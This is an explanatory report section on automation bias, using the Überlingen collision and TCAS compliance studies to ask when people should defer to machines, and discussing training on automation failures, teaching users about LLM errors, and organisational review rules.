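| 36 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. |
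| 29 | The controller repeated the order to descend. |
| 22 | TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 19 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew about traffic ahead to their right. The Boeing was coming from their left. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller was busy at the other screen. |
| 8 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people. |

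Both crews did what their companies had taught them. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could also take to mean that the controller's instructions came first. The Boeing operator's manual clearly told pilots to follow TCAS.

If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing, which had not been told to change height, stayed level. That might also have prevented the collision. Both aircraft would descend only if the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, which is what happened.

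A near miss in Japan the year before helps to explain why the machine should have priority. A controller confused two flight numbers and told the crew of the wrong aircraft, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS instructed them to climb, but they obeyed the controller, while the other aircraft's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The 747's crew avoided a collision by diving suddenly, which seriously injured nine people. TCAS issues a command only when normal separation seems to have failed, so a conflicting order from the controller may be part of the original mistake. The controller may also not know what TCAS has commanded until a crew reports it.

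According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS commands priority over controllers' instructions in November 2003. The current British rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the command immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and forbids them to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

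### Do pilots follow the rule?

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 collision-avoidance commands, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. By a strict standard, crews were following 38% of the commands correctly after eight seconds. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and the limits of the aircraft, put the figure at 55%. For commands to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33% by either method.

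Many of the other crews were moving in the right direction, but too slowly. Under the second method, another 31% of responses were "weak" in this way after eight seconds. In the remaining 14% or so, crews did nothing, overreacted or moved the wrong way. Radar also gives only approximate heights and timings, and the study did not investigate why crews failed to comply.

SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* of 3,800 pilots found a similar rate of outright failures, with pilots not following about 11% of commands. Pilots may not have counted responses that were merely too weak, which could explain much of the difference from the radar results. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) also shows that the definition of compliance matters. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time that a command was active, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs.

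Even 11% could matter a great deal. Suppose each crew independently follows 89% of commands, and ignoring one is no worse than not having TCAS. Using the simulated reductions in risk:

remaining risk = 0.89² / 62 + 2(0.89)(0.11) / 8 + 0.11² ≈ 0.049

With some crews not complying, the collision risk is about a twentieth of what it would be without TCAS, and three times what it would be if every crew complied. Non-compliance could add more risk than this, because a crew that moves the wrong way can cancel out the other crew's manoeuvre.

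Pilots most often said they didn't follow a command because they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it (45% of cases). The next most common reasons were that the command ended before they could respond (15%) and that they were close to the ground (11%). SKYbrary estimates that about 38% of the failures might have been legitimate. But seeing the other aircraft is not an accepted reason, because a pilot may be looking at the wrong one and can't see what TCAS has ordered the other crew to do. The European regulator, EASA, warned that some crews read their manuals as permission to ignore a command based on what they saw.

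As at Überlingen, two experienced management pilots flying over Switzerland in 2011 followed a controller's clearance to descend while TCAS was ordering them to climb. They passed about a kilometre from another aircraft and within 50 feet of its height. Their company's procedures already required them to obey TCAS.

Automation can take over part of the task. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the commanded manoeuvre through the autopilot or its guidance display. When Pritchett and Fleming tested automatic responses, full compliance rose, but performance got much worse on climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. Reducing unnecessary alerts might also help. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS has produced more unnecessary alerts as air traffic has grown, and that its successor, ACAS X, weighs the risk of collision against the drawbacks of alerting a crew unnecessarily.

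### When a machine should have priority

Four conditions make the TCAS rule reasonable, and two of the report's earlier cases do not meet them all.

| Condition | TCAS command | Cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen | Target from an old military database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that following it works | Large reduction in simulated collision risk | Alerts caught 85% of arrests, but most were false | No public evidence, and known problems with old entries |
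| Users know where it works | Mostly, with limits near the ground | Tested in one call centre | Not for sites that may have changed |
| There is too little time to check | About 35 seconds in total | A few seconds are enough for another question | Usually not, because a building stays where it is |
| Different choices by different people cause harm | Both aircraft may move the same way | One dispatcher makes the decision | No comparable conflict |

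The first condition applies to the whole procedure, including how the person responds. Engineers tested collision avoidance in flight and in simulated encounters based on radar records. For the models behind ACAS X, those records included nine months of tracks over much of the United States. A high score on stored data would be weaker evidence for a rule about what people should do.

Even a well-tested system can encounter situations its tests didn't cover. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS can perform badly when aircraft behave very differently from its assumptions, and that this contributed to the Überlingen collision. When the Tupolev descended despite a TCAS command to climb, the system kept ordering the Boeing to descend too. It could in principle have reversed the commands, as it did for one aircraft in a 2011 near miss after the other crew ignored an order to climb.

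TCAS also doesn't issue commands close to the ground, so pilots there have none to follow under the rule. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, has since objected that proposed legislation would require only a study of whether lowering the minimum altitude for commands in the newer ACAS X system is feasible.

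If a machine's data are out of date, a rule that people must always follow its advice makes them repeat the same mistake every time. The rule would then need an exception for old or missing data. But people can apply exceptions too broadly, and pilots already treat "I can see it" as a reason to override the machine. This is harder to do when the exception depends on a recorded fact, such as the date of the last satellite image, than when it depends on a person's confidence.

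A rule can also give priority to the safer answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A call centre might tell callers to start chest compressions if either the dispatcher or the software suspects a cardiac arrest, while a military might strike only if both the database and a recent image show a military site. The first rule would miss fewer cardiac arrests but lead to more unnecessary compressions, while the second would prevent some mistaken strikes but also block some valid ones. Both rules are proposals, and their value would depend on how many extra alarms or delays they caused.

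### Training people on the machine's failures

Warning people that an aid can fail is less effective than letting them experience a failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students managed a simulated spacecraft's air supply with an aid that detected and diagnosed faults. All of them were warned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

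The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid missed two more faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had received only a warning did almost as well after one missed fault during the test. In an emergency, that first failure might kill someone, so it is better for it to happen in training.

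But the training did not help with the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of students followed it, with no difference between the groups. The experiment was small, but an earlier one by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when it gave no alarm. Both results suggest that practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for another, so an exercise should include each kind that matters. A dispatcher who has practised only with false cardiac arrest alerts may still trust the software too much when it raises no alert.

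Checking the information didn't always help. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to reject it. This fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions can't fully prevent automation bias.

Surprise may make training exercises more useful. In the pilot survey, those whose instructors did not warn them before a TCAS command in training tended to respond better in real flights. Pilots had practised the rarer commands, such as those to cross the other aircraft's altitude, in only about 30% of training sessions. Surprise may not have caused the better responses, since airlines that train this way may differ in other respects. But Pritchett and Fleming also found that a training programme worked, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

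*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less prone to automation bias than the general public. The researchers take this as initial evidence that military training helps. But cadets also differ from the public in age and education, and the academy selected them for admission, so measuring the effect of the training would require an experiment that assigns it at random.

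#### Teaching users when an AI is wrong

Developers can also look for the kinds of question an AI often gets wrong and teach users to recognise them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes two tests of this idea. The lessons improved accuracy when people looked for traffic lights in images, perhaps partly because people relied on the AI more. They had no additional effect when people answered exam questions with a language model.

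Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. Models did have patterns of failure that people could learn, but automatic methods did not find them reliably. The researchers identified one type of school mathematics problem on which GPT-4o had a high error rate, but it accounted for only 11% of the model's errors. Someone who had learned to avoid it would still face the rest. A later model may also fail on different questions, which would make the lesson out of date.

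In their own user study, teaching helped people predict when the model would be wrong, but did not improve the answers people and the model reached together. Knowing that an answer is unreliable helps little if someone can't work out a better one. A hotel guest who learns that a guidance system fails in thick smoke also needs to know another way out.

### Rules for organisations

An organisation can depend less on one person's judgment by requiring confirmation from an independent source before anyone acts. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same output helps much less. Suppose 100 wrong targets reach a military approval desk. Eighty come from outdated records and look normal on the screen. The other 20 contain a visible inconsistency, and each reviewer notices half of those. The first reviewer catches 10 and the second catches at most 10 more, but both miss the 80 that look normal.

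One reviewer stops 10 of the 100 mistakes, and a second stops 5 more. However many reviewers were added, they could not stop more than 20 in total. A single reviewer who compared each target with a recent photograph might catch 90% of the 80 outdated ones, or 72. The photograph has to be a separate source, because a fresh summary of the same database would repeat its errors.

These numbers are invented, but experiments also give reason to doubt that an additional opinion is enough. The 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams missed correct advice in only 3.9% of cases overall, but they usually missed it when another AI had already confirmed their wrong answer.

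Rejecting advice should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. An officer who can approve a target with one click but has to write a report to reject it faces the same problem, with far more at stake.

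There is less evidence for naming one person as the checker. If five officers could check a target, each may assume that another has done it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some indirect support, noting that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But a named checker needs enough time and evidence to check the decision, and the authority to stop it. The Zurich controller was clearly responsible for both aircraft but was working alone across two screens. The German investigators recommended minimum staffing and backup telephones.

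Limiting the pace of approvals would preserve time for checking. If software proposed more targets than analysts could check in a day, the rest would have to wait, or a commander would have to accept responsibility for approving them unchecked. No experiment described here has tested such a limit. It would suit decisions that can wait, but in an emergency call centre, a patient in cardiac arrest could die while the caller waited in a queue.
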